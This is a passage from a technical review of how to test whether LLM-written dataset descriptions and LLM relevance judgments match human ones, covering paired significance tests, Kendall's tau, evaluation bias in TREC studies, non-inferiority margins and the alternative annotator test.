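If a paper doesn't report b + c, the number of questions on which only one of the two indexes succeeds, readers can calculate it from a published test statistic. For the standard version of McNemar's test, b + c equals (c − b)² divided by the statistic. A bound on the p-value can also narrow the possible counts. In the spintronics study, the exact version of the test gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁵ only if the image indexes never found a figure that the caption index missed.

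Printing the counts is much simpler. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), which compares ways of having one LLM revise another's answers, reports them for every test.

### Who wrote the human descriptions

The large gain in London is good evidence that LLM descriptions can improve on what a data portal already has, but much weaker evidence about how they compare with expert descriptions. Gan and colleagues note that they compared the LLM with descriptions "in the wild", some of them poor, and plan to repeat the test with carefully written human ones. Across the whole portal, about 8% of datasets had no description. Publishers may also have had little reason to write for searchers who ask questions in full sentences.

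The Zenodo authors were experts in catalysis, but many had no training in describing data for other people. Some pasted in the title or abstract of their paper. An LLM that matches these descriptions may still do worse than a trained data curator, who might have described the files instead.

In the atlas study, the human writers were specialists describing pictures in their own field, and the LLM's descriptions performed much worse. But the comparison favored the specialists. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and a larger one might have done much better. Qwen3-VL-8B was also given only the picture, while the person who wrote the caption may have known where a rock came from or how a patient died. An expert given only the picture might also have struggled.

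A fairer test would give experts and the LLM the same source material, instructions and word limit. Length matters because a longer text has more words for a query to match. On Zenodo, the LLM descriptions averaged about 2,000 characters and the originals about 800.

### Queries that share words with the descriptions

LLM-written queries can favour LLM descriptions if both come from the same text. For the London datasets, Gemini wrote the queries from the dataset titles, and the instructions for the LLM descriptions also included those titles. One query is for "the official dataset titled 'Police Force Strength'". An LLM description of that dataset probably repeats the title. Publishers don't need to repeat it, because the portal shows the title above their description.

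The researchers left titles out of both indexes. A real portal usually includes them, which would help the publishers' descriptions and might remove part of the LLM's lead. The study also names only two text-writing models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma, both from Google. The queries and descriptions therefore came from the same model or from related ones, which may use similar phrases.

On Zenodo, an LLM wrote the questions from summaries of the papers. Both sets of descriptions shared wording with those questions, because the LLM that wrote the new descriptions had also seen the papers, and some of the original descriptions were copies of the papers' abstracts. The published results do not show which set benefited more from this overlap.

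Kolluru and Sportsman (2026), in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, illustrate how much results can depend on how the test queries were written. They searched a library of instruction files for AI agents by keyword matching alone and by keyword matching combined with a measure of similarity in meaning. On 37 queries that an author had written while reading the files' descriptions, each method found the right file in the top five for 35. On 117 queries from another team, which had rejected any that echoed the descriptions, keyword matching succeeded for 50.4% and the combined method for 73.5%.

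On the first set of queries alone, the two methods would have seemed equally good, but one was 23 points better on the second set. Some of the drop may have other causes, since the second set came from different people and included vague requests. But shared wording can hide a difference as well as create one, because both methods will succeed almost every time if every query repeats wording from both descriptions.

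The atlas study largely avoided this problem because GPT-5.4-pro saw only the names of broad topics when it wrote the queries, but this meant that someone had to grade the results by hand. Zafeiriou and colleagues acknowledge that their queries use the vocabulary of the field, which may still have favoured the specialists' captions. Queries from real users would be better evidence, and the people collecting them should not have read either set of descriptions. Researchers who already have LLM-written queries can at least count how many words each query shares with each description, and check whether the LLM's lead disappears among queries with little overlap.

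### How the search software affects the comparison

Whether a search finds a dataset depends on the search software as well as the description. In *Faithful or Findable?*, Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026) had the LLM GPT-5.4-mini rewrite the titles, descriptions and other catalogue details of 996 datasets. They tested the rewritten records on 37 search topics, using both keyword search and dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of meaning. Their main measure was nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant results are nearer the top.

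| | nDCG, keyword | nDCG, dense | Mean reciprocal rank, keyword | Mean reciprocal rank, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.449 | 0.563 | 0.687 | 0.783 |
| LLM rewrite | 0.478 | 0.577 | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| LLM rewrite using a summary of the data | 0.464 | 0.565 | 0.749 | 0.727 |

The simple rewrite raised the mean reciprocal rank by 0.11 with keyword search but lowered it slightly with dense retrieval, possibly because the rewrite added synonyms that only keyword search needs. With only 37 topics, the reversal could also be due to chance. Changing the software improved nDCG for the original text by 0.11, far more than any rewrite did.

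Good search software can hide a difference between human and LLM descriptions because it may find the target even when the description is poor. If both indexes succeed on 95% of queries, neither has much room to do better. Poor software can also hide a difference. Graziani and colleagues note that many programs for turning text into numerical representations accept only 250 or 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so useful detail at the end of a long description doesn't affect the results. The researchers avoided this by splitting long descriptions into parts.

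Mistakes elsewhere in the system can make good descriptions look bad. In the atlas study, software had to match each caption to its picture. With the best matching method, the specialists' captions gave a correct first result for 96% of the dental queries. With Docling, a widely used document-reading program, the same captions did so for 45%, largely because many pictures ended up without a caption.

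An older experiment shows that search software can even work better with text that people find almost useless. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) gave an image-search program a caption and ten nearly identical frames from a video, and had it pick the frame the caption described. The captions were the queries rather than part of the index. Over 1,872 trials, the program was right 27.9% of the time with captions from a neural network and 17.4% with human ones, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

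The researchers then gave people 1,044 of the same trials. Participants chose the right frame 54.3% of the time with human captions but only 12.8% with the neural ones. The neural captions were often obviously wrong, such as one describing a water bottle "with a dog in it". The program may have done well with them because it and the neural captioner both relied on the same image-recognition model, CLIP. The human writers had seen all ten frames, so they often mentioned small details that the program could not use.

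That captioning system was much weaker than current LLMs, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how they would perform. The experiment is still a reason to repeat a description swap with at least two unrelated search programs, and to check that people, too, can use the descriptions.

### Easy to find but inaccurate

Two sets of descriptions can have equal hit rates but differ in accuracy. Terrenzi and Ayvaz split the LLM's text for 150 datasets into separate claims, and a second LLM checked each one against the evidence. For the simple rewrite, which had the highest nDCG with both kinds of software, the evidence supported only 53% of the claims. It contradicted 5%, partly supported 9% and was insufficient to decide the remaining third. When the first LLM also had a summary of the data, the evidence supported 82% of the claims. The two rewrites differed by less than 0.015 in nDCG, so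 a search test alone would have missed most of the difference between them.

The 53% figure probably understates the accuracy of the simple rewrite. The checker compared the rewrite only with the original text, so a true statement about the data counted as unsupported if the publisher had not mentioned it. The researchers did not check the original descriptions for errors, so the study does not show whether the LLM was less accurate than the publishers.

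Some descriptions are written for search engines rather than readers. *AutoDDG* (2025) describes a system that asks an LLM to add as many related terms and synonyms as possible, with less attention to readability. In its example, the search description of a dataset of wind measurements from 13 May to 12 June 2003 lists uses such as evaluating wind turbines and studying the effect of climate change on wind patterns. One month of measurements cannot show the effect of climate change, but the added words could make the dataset appear in searches about it.

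Hit@k barely penalises a false claim in a description. Suppose the claim puts the wind dataset second in a search for long-term climate records, and the right dataset comes fourth. The search still counts as a hit at k = 5, although the user has to read and reject an irrelevant result. The false claim affects the score only if it pushes the right dataset out of the top five.

Users also need descriptions after they have found a dataset. A later paper, *Less Is More?* (Gan, Das and colleagues, 2026), lists eight features of a good dataset description, including where the data came from and what its limitations are. One example is a crime dataset in which 5% of the locations are missing. Few people would put that in a query, so leaving it out of the description would rarely change a hit rate, but the omission could mislead someone who uses the data to compare neighbourhoods.

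A portal that wants to replace its descriptions should therefore check factual accuracy as well as search results. It could take a random sample of datasets, mix the human and LLM descriptions, and have people who know the data mark each claim as true, false or impossible to verify. They should also note important omissions, since a very short description can be free of errors just because it contains so few claims.

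## Studies of LLM relevance judgments in whole test collections

A new relevance judgment changes a search system's score but not the results it returns, unlike a new description, which changes the results themselves. Anyone who replaces human judgments with LLM ones therefore needs to know whether the new scores lead to the same conclusions about which systems are better.

### How a test collection ranks search systems

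To compare systems on a test collection, researchers run each system on every query, score its results against the relevance judgments, and rank the systems by their average scores. Much of the evidence comes from TREC, an annual series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TREC's assessors cannot read millions of documents, so they judge a pool of the systems' top results. Documents outside the pool usually count as non-relevant.

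The usual score is nDCG. In its simplest form, each result contributes its relevance grade divided by log₂(position + 1), so a document counts in full at position 1 and half as much at position 3. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score from 0 to 1. nDCG@20 uses only the top 20 results.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

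If human judgments give the order A, B, C, D and LLM judgments give A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs keep their order and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.9 means 5% of pairs have swapped.

Fernandes and colleagues, who built the Brazilian court collection, use a convention from the retrieval researcher Ellen Voorhees that treats rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9 and as noticeably different if it is below 0.8. The higher threshold comes from her observation that rankings based on different human assessors generally correlate above 0.9 (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*).

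### Agreement over all systems and over the best ones

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) compared LLM and expert relevance judgments at TREC 2024 in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs (sets of ranked results). GPT-4o graded the pooled passages with UMBRELA, an open-source version of Bing's labelling method. NIST's assessors graded the passages for 27 of the queries without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

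Over those 27 queries, tau between the two rankings was 0.89 for nDCG@20 and 0.94 for nDCG@100. On single queries, tau for nDCG@20 averaged 0.55. The two sets of labels therefore ordered roughly 22% of pairs of runs differently on a typical query, but only about 5% when scores were averaged over all 27. Many errors that help a run on one query hurt it on another, so they partly cancel. With random samples of nine queries, tau averaged 0.77.

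GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, labeling an average of 108 passages per query non-relevant compared with their 172. However, it was not wrong in every disagreement. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. GPT-4o labeled the passage non-relevant, and the researchers agreed with that label.

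Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that LLM judgments can replace manual ones for measuring a run's overall effectiveness. They acknowledged that no second person judged the same queries, so the study cannot show whether a second assessor would have reached a tau above 0.89.

Tau also gives every pair of runs the same weight, even when one run is obviously worse. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated it for the best runs in the same data. It was about 0.84 for the top 60 but only 0.51 for the top 20, where 24% of pairs were ordered differently under the two sets of labels. Comparisons among the best runs matter most to researchers, who usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

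The following year's results show a similar pattern. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 46 runs under human labels and under the combined labels of several LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By nDCG@30, the top ten runs are the same under both sets of labels, as are the runs in first and second place. But 11 of the 45 pairs within the top ten are in opposite orders, giving a tau of 0.51.

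Some of this reordering would probably happen with a second group of human assessors too. Under the human labels, the runs ranked fourth to ninth score within 0.013 of one another, based on only 22 queries. A low tau among runs with such similar scores shows that the conclusions are unstable, but not how much of the instability comes from the LLM.

### Rankings under different measures

The Brazilian collection has four human annotators for the same queries, which allows a comparison that the TREC studies lack. Fernandes and colleagues tested three models with two prompts each. All six combinations labeled fewer pairs "irrelevant" than any human annotator did (26% to 52%, compared with 57% to 67%). They then ranked fifteen search systems over 46 queries using each annotator's labels and compared the results with the ranking from the human annotators' average grades.

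Two auditors judged nearly all the pairs, while the other two left 99 and 87 unjudged. The table gives Kendall's tau with the reference ranking.

| Measure | LLMs | Auditors with nearly complete judgments | Auditors with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.85, 0.92 | 0.77, 0.79 |
| Precision@10 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.67, 0.86 |
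| Recall@10 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.89, 0.92 | 0.16, 0.30 |

The LLMs did about as well as the more complete auditors on mean reciprocal rank, and some did nearly as well on nDCG. They were clearly behind on recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds. The collection has only about 6.5 relevant documents per query, so one doubtful label can change a system's recall on a query by about 15 percentage points.

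Fernandes and colleagues suggest that LLM judgments may be a more stable basis for ranking systems than a single human annotator's. The table supports this only weakly, because the very low human figures come from the two auditors with gaps. But the humans also had an advantage, because every auditor's grades formed part of the reference. Eight of the fifteen systems were versions of BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, so the rankings contain less independent information than rankings of fifteen unrelated systems would.

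Rankings can be similar even when many labels differ. Fernandes and Pereira had the low-cost model JEV relabel the same collection. It matched the reference label on only 55% of pairs, but tau was 0.92 for nDCG@10 and 0.90 for mean reciprocal rank. On a collection of legislative proposals, it matched 65% of labels, and tau was 0.93 and 0.92 for the same two measures.

### Agreement about which differences are significant

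Two sets of labels can produce similar system rankings but different conclusions about which differences between systems are significant. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) examined this in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They used five years of TREC data, with 595 to 4,950 pairs of runs per year. They tested each pair twice, once with human labels and once with GPT-4 labels, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test based on the ranks of the differences.

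The GPT-4 labels gave a significant result for 80% to 98% of the pairs that were significant with human labels, depending on the year and the measure. They also gave a significant result for 54% to 94% of the pairs that were not significant with human labels, which Otero and colleagues call false positives.

Much of this excess came from the difference in sample size. The human labels covered 43 to 82 queries a year and the GPT-4 labels 146 to 618, so the GPT-4 tests had more power. When the researchers drew equal numbers of queries, the false positive rate fell to between 36% and 72%. Agreement on the significant pairs also fell, to between 68% and 94%.

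Even those lower rates reflect more than labelling errors, because the human and GPT-4 labels covered entirely different queries, and a non-significant result with human labels does not show that two systems are equally good. Suppose two systems differ, and a test with the available number of queries has 50% power to detect the difference. Human labels will miss it half the time. When they do, equally good human labels on a fresh set of queries will still find it half the time, which gives a "false positive" rate of 50% even if every label is correct. The study does not compare two sets of human labels, which would show how much of the rate this effect explains.

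The agreement figures may also be too high. The study used two-sided tests and counted a pair as agreement if both results were significant, so two significant results favouring opposite systems would count as agreement.

The study's results for top systems also vary across query sets. For nDCG, tau between the human and GPT-4 rankings was 0.80 to 0.90, but a measure that gives more weight to the first few places ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. For average precision, the same top-weighted measure ranged from 0.11 to 0.52. In the 2020 data, 13 of the 59 runs held the same position in both nDCG rankings.

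McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2025) found almost the opposite pattern in *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*. They relabeled the 2019 and 2020 TREC collections with Llama 3 and used a stricter test that corrects for the large number of pairs.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs significant with human labels | 173 | 714 |
| Of these, missed with LLM labels | 85 (49%) | 384 (54%) |
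| Pairs not significant with human labels | 292 | 997 |
| Of these, significant with LLM labels | 0 | 3 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.85 | 0.86 |

A researcher using these LLM labels would rarely report a difference that the human labels did not support, but would miss about half of the differences found with human labels. The contrast with GPT-4 could come from the model, the queries or the stricter test, so neither pattern is a general property of LLM judgments. The tau values do not reveal the missed differences.

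Counting significant results can also hide errors. McKechnie and colleagues describe a set of labels that gives the same number of significant pairs as the human labels and a tau of 0.92, but produces ten false positives and misses ten real differences.

### Errors that favour one system

A significance test assumes the relevance judgments are correct. It accounts for the chance that a different sample of queries would change the result, but not for the chance that the labels are biased.

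Suppose systems A and B each return ten documents for a query, with no overlap. By the human labels, six of A's documents and five of B's are relevant. An LLM's labels match the human labels on 18 of the 20 documents, or 90%. The LLM labels one of A's relevant documents as non-relevant and one of B's non-relevant documents as relevant.

| Labels | Relevant results from A | Relevant results from B | Better system |
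|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 5 | A |
| LLM, both errors favour B | 5 | 6 | B |
| LLM, random errors on 10% of documents | 5.8 on average | 5.0 on average | A |

Random errors shrink A's lead over B by a fifth, but A still leads on average. Errors that favour B put B ahead, even though the LLM agrees with the human equally often in both cases.

Now suppose the pattern holds on average over 50 queries. A leads by 0.1 in precision@10 with human labels, and B leads by 0.1 with LLM labels. If the per-query difference has a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.25/√50, or 0.035. Each result is 2.8 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.007. With 200 queries, each would be 5.7 standard errors from zero, so the wrong conclusion would look more certain.

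Let δ be the average difference between two systems with correct labels, s the average error that the LLM labels add to that difference, and σ the standard deviation of the measured difference across queries. As the number of queries N grows, the measured average approaches δ + s and its standard error, σ/√N, approaches zero. If s has the opposite sign to δ and is larger in magnitude, then with enough queries the test will almost always favour the wrong system.

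LLM labels make it affordable to test on thousands of queries, and with that many, even a small s matters. If two systems are equally good, the test should find a significant difference only 5% of the time. When σ is 0.15 and s is 0.02, it finds one about 16% of the time with 50 queries, 47% with 200 and 99% with 1,000.

An LLM that is equally lenient towards every system need not cause this problem, because the error has to depend on the system. That could happen in several ways. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, grouped query-document pairs by similarity of meaning and found that disagreement between LLMs and humans was concentrated in particular groups. Disagreement was greatest for queries that ask for definitions, concern policy or are ambiguous. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs had difficulty when only a short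 passage in a long document was relevant. LLM labels could therefore undervalue a system that is especially good at finding such documents.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) gives an extreme example without an LLM. The researchers labelled passages according to their BM25 scores, so passages that BM25-like systems return got the highest grades. The resulting ranking had a negative tau with the human-based ranking. Labels based on semantic similarity scores also agreed poorly with human labels in two of the collections, but their tau was above 0.85.

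A similar problem could arise when an LLM judges a system that itself uses an LLM to rank results. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this with "oracle" rankings, which they built by sorting passages according to the human labels. These are some of the nDCG@10 scores for the 2019 TREC queries:

| How the results were ranked | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro labels |
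|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The oracle scores well above the LLM ranking with the human labels but below it with the Gemini labels. Balog and colleagues interpret this as a substantial bias towards LLM-based rankings.

The comparison probably overstates that bias, because the oracle had access to the human answers. The oracle benefits from every mistake and personal preference in the human labels, and a second human assessor would probably give it a lower score too. BM25 is a fairer comparison because it used neither set of labels. Gemini 1.5 Flash beats BM25 by 0.241 with human labels and 0.235 with Gemini 1.5 Pro labels, which suggests that the Pro labels give it no extra advantage, although scores close to the maximum of 1 may hide one. When Gemini 1.5 Flash also supplies the labels, its lead grows to 0.272.

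The study's paired t-tests show that human and Gemini 1.5 Pro labels can lead to different conclusions about real systems. One pair of LLM-based rankers differed significantly when scored with human labels (p < 0.001) but not when scored with Gemini labels. Another pair differed significantly only when scored with Gemini labels, and this held in both years of data.

### The debate over replacing assessors

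The practical argument for replacing assessors is that LLM labels allow much larger evaluations. At TREC 2024, GPT-4o labelled all 301 queries, while assessors had time to judge only 27 by the standard method. Upadhyay and colleagues also tried two cheaper combinations, in which assessors edited GPT-4o's labels or judged only the passages it had not rejected. Neither brought the rankings noticeably closer to the fully manual ones than GPT-4o's labels alone did, so the researchers saw no clear benefit from involving assessors. This evidence is fairly weak because each method covered a different set of about 30 queries.

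Clarke and Dietz reply that a correlation between LLM and human rankings of existing systems may not last once developers know how an LLM will judge their systems. Clarke's team had entered a run at TREC 2024 to demonstrate this. They pooled the top results of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o judge them, and submitted the passages ordered by those judgments. The run came fifth with LLM labels and 28th with human labels.

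They also simulated every team using UMBRELA to reorder its results. Tau between the LLM-based and human-based rankings fell to 0.63 for the top 60 runs and −0.40 for the top five. Twelve runs had nDCG scores above 0.95 with the LLM labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human labels.

In the same simulation, reordering the results with UMBRELA consistently improved the runs' scores with human labels, so its judgments contained useful information about relevance. But the judgments could no longer distinguish between systems that had already used that information. Better models may make fewer errors than GPT-4o, which is more than two years old, but this problem would remain whenever a system and its judge make the same errors.

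Clarke and Dietz's more basic objection is that an LLM's relevance label is a prediction, like a search system's own score, and that only people can say what is useful to people. But a NIST assessor is also guessing what somebody else wanted. At Bing, the LLM predicted searchers' own preferences slightly better than Microsoft's employees did. That result weakens the case for treating any human assessor as the final authority, though it still depended on feedback from human searchers.

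Balog et al. and Saha et al. favour using LLMs to reduce human judging rather than eliminate it. The 2025 TREC evaluation used both human and LLM labels. Upadhyay et al. describe the LLM labels as a reliable substitute at the level of whole runs, with more disagreement on individual queries. It is therefore reasonable to use LLM labels to separate better systems from worse ones in a varied group. Human labels are much safer for testing whether a new LLM-based system beats the best existing one, because the differences are small and the LLM judge may make the same errors as the system.

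### Choosing a paired test for two systems

The right test depends on the score that each query gives.

| Score for each query | Examples | Suitable paired test |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Hit@k, whether the first result is relevant | McNemar's test |
| Graded | nDCG, average precision, reciprocal rank | t-test, permutation test or bootstrap |

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, as in the example with systems A and B. It works well with 50 or more queries unless a few extreme differences dominate the average. The permutation test and bootstrap are useful alternatives for smaller or more uneven samples, but no method can make up for having very few queries.

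The Wilcoxon test that Otero and colleagues used does not test the average difference, so it can favour the system with the lower average. Suppose system A beats system B by 0.02 on 41 queries and loses by 0.20 on nine. B's average is higher by about 0.02, but the Wilcoxon test favours A with a p-value of about 0.02, because it uses only the rank of each difference by size and A wins on many more queries.

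In all these tests, the item is a query. The 812 labelled pairs in the Brazilian collection come from 46 queries, so a comparison of two search systems has 46 items. McNemar's test on the raw labels would compare the annotators instead of the systems.

Kendall's tau also needs a measure of uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues resampled their 46 queries 10,000 times and recalculated tau each time. Most of the 90% intervals for the LLMs extended below 0.9, even where the observed tau was above 0.9. Resampling queries leaves the labels unchanged, so these intervals do not account for possible errors in the reference labels.

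To estimate the systematic error s for two systems, A and B, researchers can have people judge both systems' results for a random sample of queries. For each query, they subtract A's lead over B with human labels from its lead with LLM labels. In the example, this gives −0.1 − 0.1, or −0.2. The average over the sample estimates s, and a paired bootstrap gives its confidence interval. The estimate applies only to those two systems, so evaluating a new kind of search system requires a new sample of human judgments.

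## Tests that can support a claim of matching

McNemar's test, the paired t-test and the permutation test all take "no difference" as the null hypothesis, so a non-significant result from any of them is weak evidence of a match. For stronger evidence, researchers have to reverse the hypotheses: they assume that the LLM is worse than the expert by an amount that matters, and test whether the data rule this out.

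The reversal also removes the advantage of a small study, because a researcher with too few queries now cannot claim a match even if there is one.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

Both kinds of test need a margin, which is the largest difference that the researchers agree in advance to treat as unimportant. Suppose a library chooses five percentage points of search success. The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is then that the LLM descriptions lose five points or more. The test statistic is

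z = (accuracy difference + margin) / standard error

In the 200-query table, the LLM descriptions were 4 points behind, with a standard error of 2.99 points, so z = (−4 + 5)/2.99 = 0.33 and the one-sided p-value is 0.37. The library cannot claim that the LLM descriptions are good enough, although McNemar's test showed no significant difference (p = 0.18).

An equivalence test also has to rule out that the LLM descriptions are better by five points or more. The usual method, the two one-sided tests procedure, adds a second test to the non-inferiority test. For the library, the second test has z = (−4 − 5)/2.99 = −3.01 and p = 0.001. The data are good evidence against a five-point gain but not against a five-point loss. Equivalence requires both tests to be significant, so the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger one, 0.37. Running each test at the 5% level does not raise the error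 rate to 10%, because the true difference cannot be both below −5 and above +5.

A confidence interval leads to the same conclusions. Two tests at 5% each show equivalence when the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. For the 200 queries, the interval runs from −8.9 to +0.9, so it doesn't show equivalence because its lower end is below −5. Non-inferiority depends only on the lower end. Researchers often test it at the stricter one-sided level of 2.5%, which corresponds to the 95% interval. Here, the lower end of that interval is −9.9.

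McNemar's test and a non-inferiority test can give any combination of results:

| Queries | Expert only – LLM only | 95% interval | McNemar's test | Non-inferior (5 points)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22 – 14 | −9.9 to +1.9 | not significant | not shown |
| 2,000 | 180 – 180 | −1.9 to +1.9 | not significant | yes |
| 10,000 | 40 – 10 | −0.44 to −0.16 | LLM worse | yes |
| 1,000 | 130 – 50 | −10.6 to −5.4 | LLM worse | not shown |

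In the third row, the LLM descriptions are almost certainly worse, but by far less than the library cares about.

If both descriptions succeed on all 54 queries, the simple standard error is zero, and the LLM would pass with any margin, however small. Nam (1997) and Tango (1998) developed tests for paired proportions that avoid this by calculating the standard error as if the true loss equalled the margin. For the 54 queries and a five-point margin, this method gives a p-value of 0.046, which is not significant at the 2.5% level. For the 200-query table, the p-value is still 0.37.

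Tests of matching usually need several hundred queries. If there is no true difference, the number needed for a non-inferiority test with 80% power is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / margin²

where d is the discordant share. With 18% discordance and a five-point margin, this is about 565. An equivalence test at 5% on each side replaces the numbers in brackets with 1.645 and 1.28, since the result can now fail at either end, and needs about 617.

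| Margin | Non-inferiority, no true difference | Equivalence, no true difference | Non-inferiority, LLM truly 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 141 | 154 | 174 |
| 5 points | 565 | 617 | 883 |
| 3 points | 1,570 | 1,713 | 3,530 |
| 2 points | 3,532 | 3,854 | 14,120 |

Planning for a true difference of exactly zero is risky, as the last column shows. An LLM that is one point worse is acceptable under a two-point margin, but proving that it is acceptable takes four times as many queries as it would if the true difference were zero. If several queries share a document, the query counts must also be multiplied by the design effect.

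With only 200 queries and 36 discordant pairs, the library could have shown equivalence only if the pairs had split 18 to 18. To show non-inferiority at the 2.5% level, the LLM descriptions would have had to win at least 19 of the 36.

Non-inferiority is the more useful claim for most replacements, because better search results are rarely a problem. In the London experiment, the LLM descriptions beat the publishers' by more than 15 points on first results, so they would fail an equivalence test with a five-point margin.

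### Choosing a margin

Researchers need to justify their margin without relying on the results. A library that chose its margin after seeing the results could always find one wide enough to support a claim of non-inferiority. The 200-query data, for example, would support that claim with a ten-point margin. Publishing the confidence interval lets readers apply their own margin.

A fixed margin in percentage points is a much looser standard for a system that rarely fails, so it helps to work out how many more of users' searches would fail. If expert descriptions succeed on 76% of queries, a five-point loss raises the failure rate from 24% to 29%, about a fifth more failed searches. If they succeed on 98%, the same loss raises the failure rate from 2% to 7%, more than three times as many failed searches.

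The margin should also be smaller than the benefit of having the annotations at all. In the Brazilian court collection, the human summaries added only four percentage points to the share of relevant documents that one keyword-search system found. With a five-point margin, LLM summaries could pass the test even if they were slightly worse than no summaries.

The acceptable loss from using an LLM can also be based on how much results change when one expert replaces another. If two cataloguers' descriptions of the same datasets differ by three points in search success, and the library already accepts either, it would be odd to reject an LLM for a two-point loss. This reasoning works only if the library is right to accept that variation and has estimated it well, since a difference between two people on a small sample may be mostly noise.

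Small losses can accumulate over repeated replacements. A library might show that one LLM is within five points of its experts, and a year later that a cheaper LLM is within five points of the first. The cheaper one could be almost ten points worse than the experts. The library should compare each new model with the original expert descriptions, or at least use a margin that accounts for the loss already accepted.

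Careless measurement can also help an LLM pass a non-inferiority test. Random errors in the reference shrink the measured difference between two annotators, so a true loss of eight points could appear to fall within a five-point margin. The same noise that makes a difference harder to detect in an ordinary significance test can therefore make non-inferiority easier to show. One safeguard is to add a third index with deliberately poor descriptions, such as ones cut to a few words. If the experiment cannot distinguish these from the experts' descriptions, passing the test is only weak evidence that an LLM matches the experts.

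### The alternative annotator test

A margin in points of accuracy requires known correct answers. For relevance judgments, researchers often have only the labels of several people who disagree. Some therefore count an LLM as a match if it agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure of this kind for at least three human annotators who labelled the same items. Suppose three auditors, A, B and C, and an LLM have each judged the same 100 documents.

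1. Set auditor A aside. For each document, calculate the share of the remaining auditors who agree with A and the share who agree with the LLM.
2. Count how often each is closer to the remaining auditors. Say that A is closer on 15 documents, the LLM is closer on 10, and they tie on 75.
3. Calculate each one's advantage probability, which is the share of documents on which it does at least as well as the other. Ties count for both, so A scores 90% and the LLM 85%.
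4. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from A's score, because people cost more than an LLM. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the LLM's score is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat for auditors B and C, and correct for having run three tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of auditors against whom the LLM's result is significant. The LLM passes if this is at least one half.

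The ties cancel in step 4, so the two scores differ by (15 − 10)/100, or five percentage points. This difference has the same form as the accuracy difference in McNemar's test, and the cost allowance is a non-inferiority margin. The LLM beats auditor A with an allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.002) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p = 0.16).

For step 5, Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are mistaken. The procedure allows for related tests, which occur here because each auditor's labels are also used to judge the others. With three tests and a 5% rate, the researcher sorts the p-values and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. If the p-values are 0.002, 0.015 and 0.04, only the first two are significant. The LLM's winning rate is then two thirds, so it passes overall.

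The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Calderon and colleagues give experts the largest allowance because their work costs more and they are usually more reliable, which makes them harder to match. When they tested different values, almost every LLM failed on every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05, and almost every LLM passed when it was above 0.3.

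An allowance of 0.2 is very generous. Suppose that each auditor is closer to the others on 36 of 200 documents and the LLM is closer on 14. By McNemar's test, each auditor would be significantly better than the LLM (p = 0.002). Yet the LLM would win against all three in the alternative annotator test (p = 0.005 for each). Saving money on auditors does not help people who search the collection, so the consequences of labelling errors are a better basis for the allowance. Calderon and colleagues list those consequences among the acceptable justifications and allow any value that researchers can defend.

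The test was applied to six LLMs from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. With simple prompts, GPT-4o passed on six datasets. The results were worse where the annotators were experts, despite the larger allowance for experts. On two of the three expert datasets, no model passed, and on the third only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped some models pass on one of those two datasets, in which experts rated summaries.

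Very uneven labels can make the test too easy to pass. In one part of the summary dataset, 89% of the majority ratings were 5 out of 5, so a model that always answered 5 would tie on most items and pass. Relevance judgments often have the same problem, because most documents in a pool are irrelevant to the query. The paper's remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of the frequency of its majority label, so that rare labels count as much in total as common ones.

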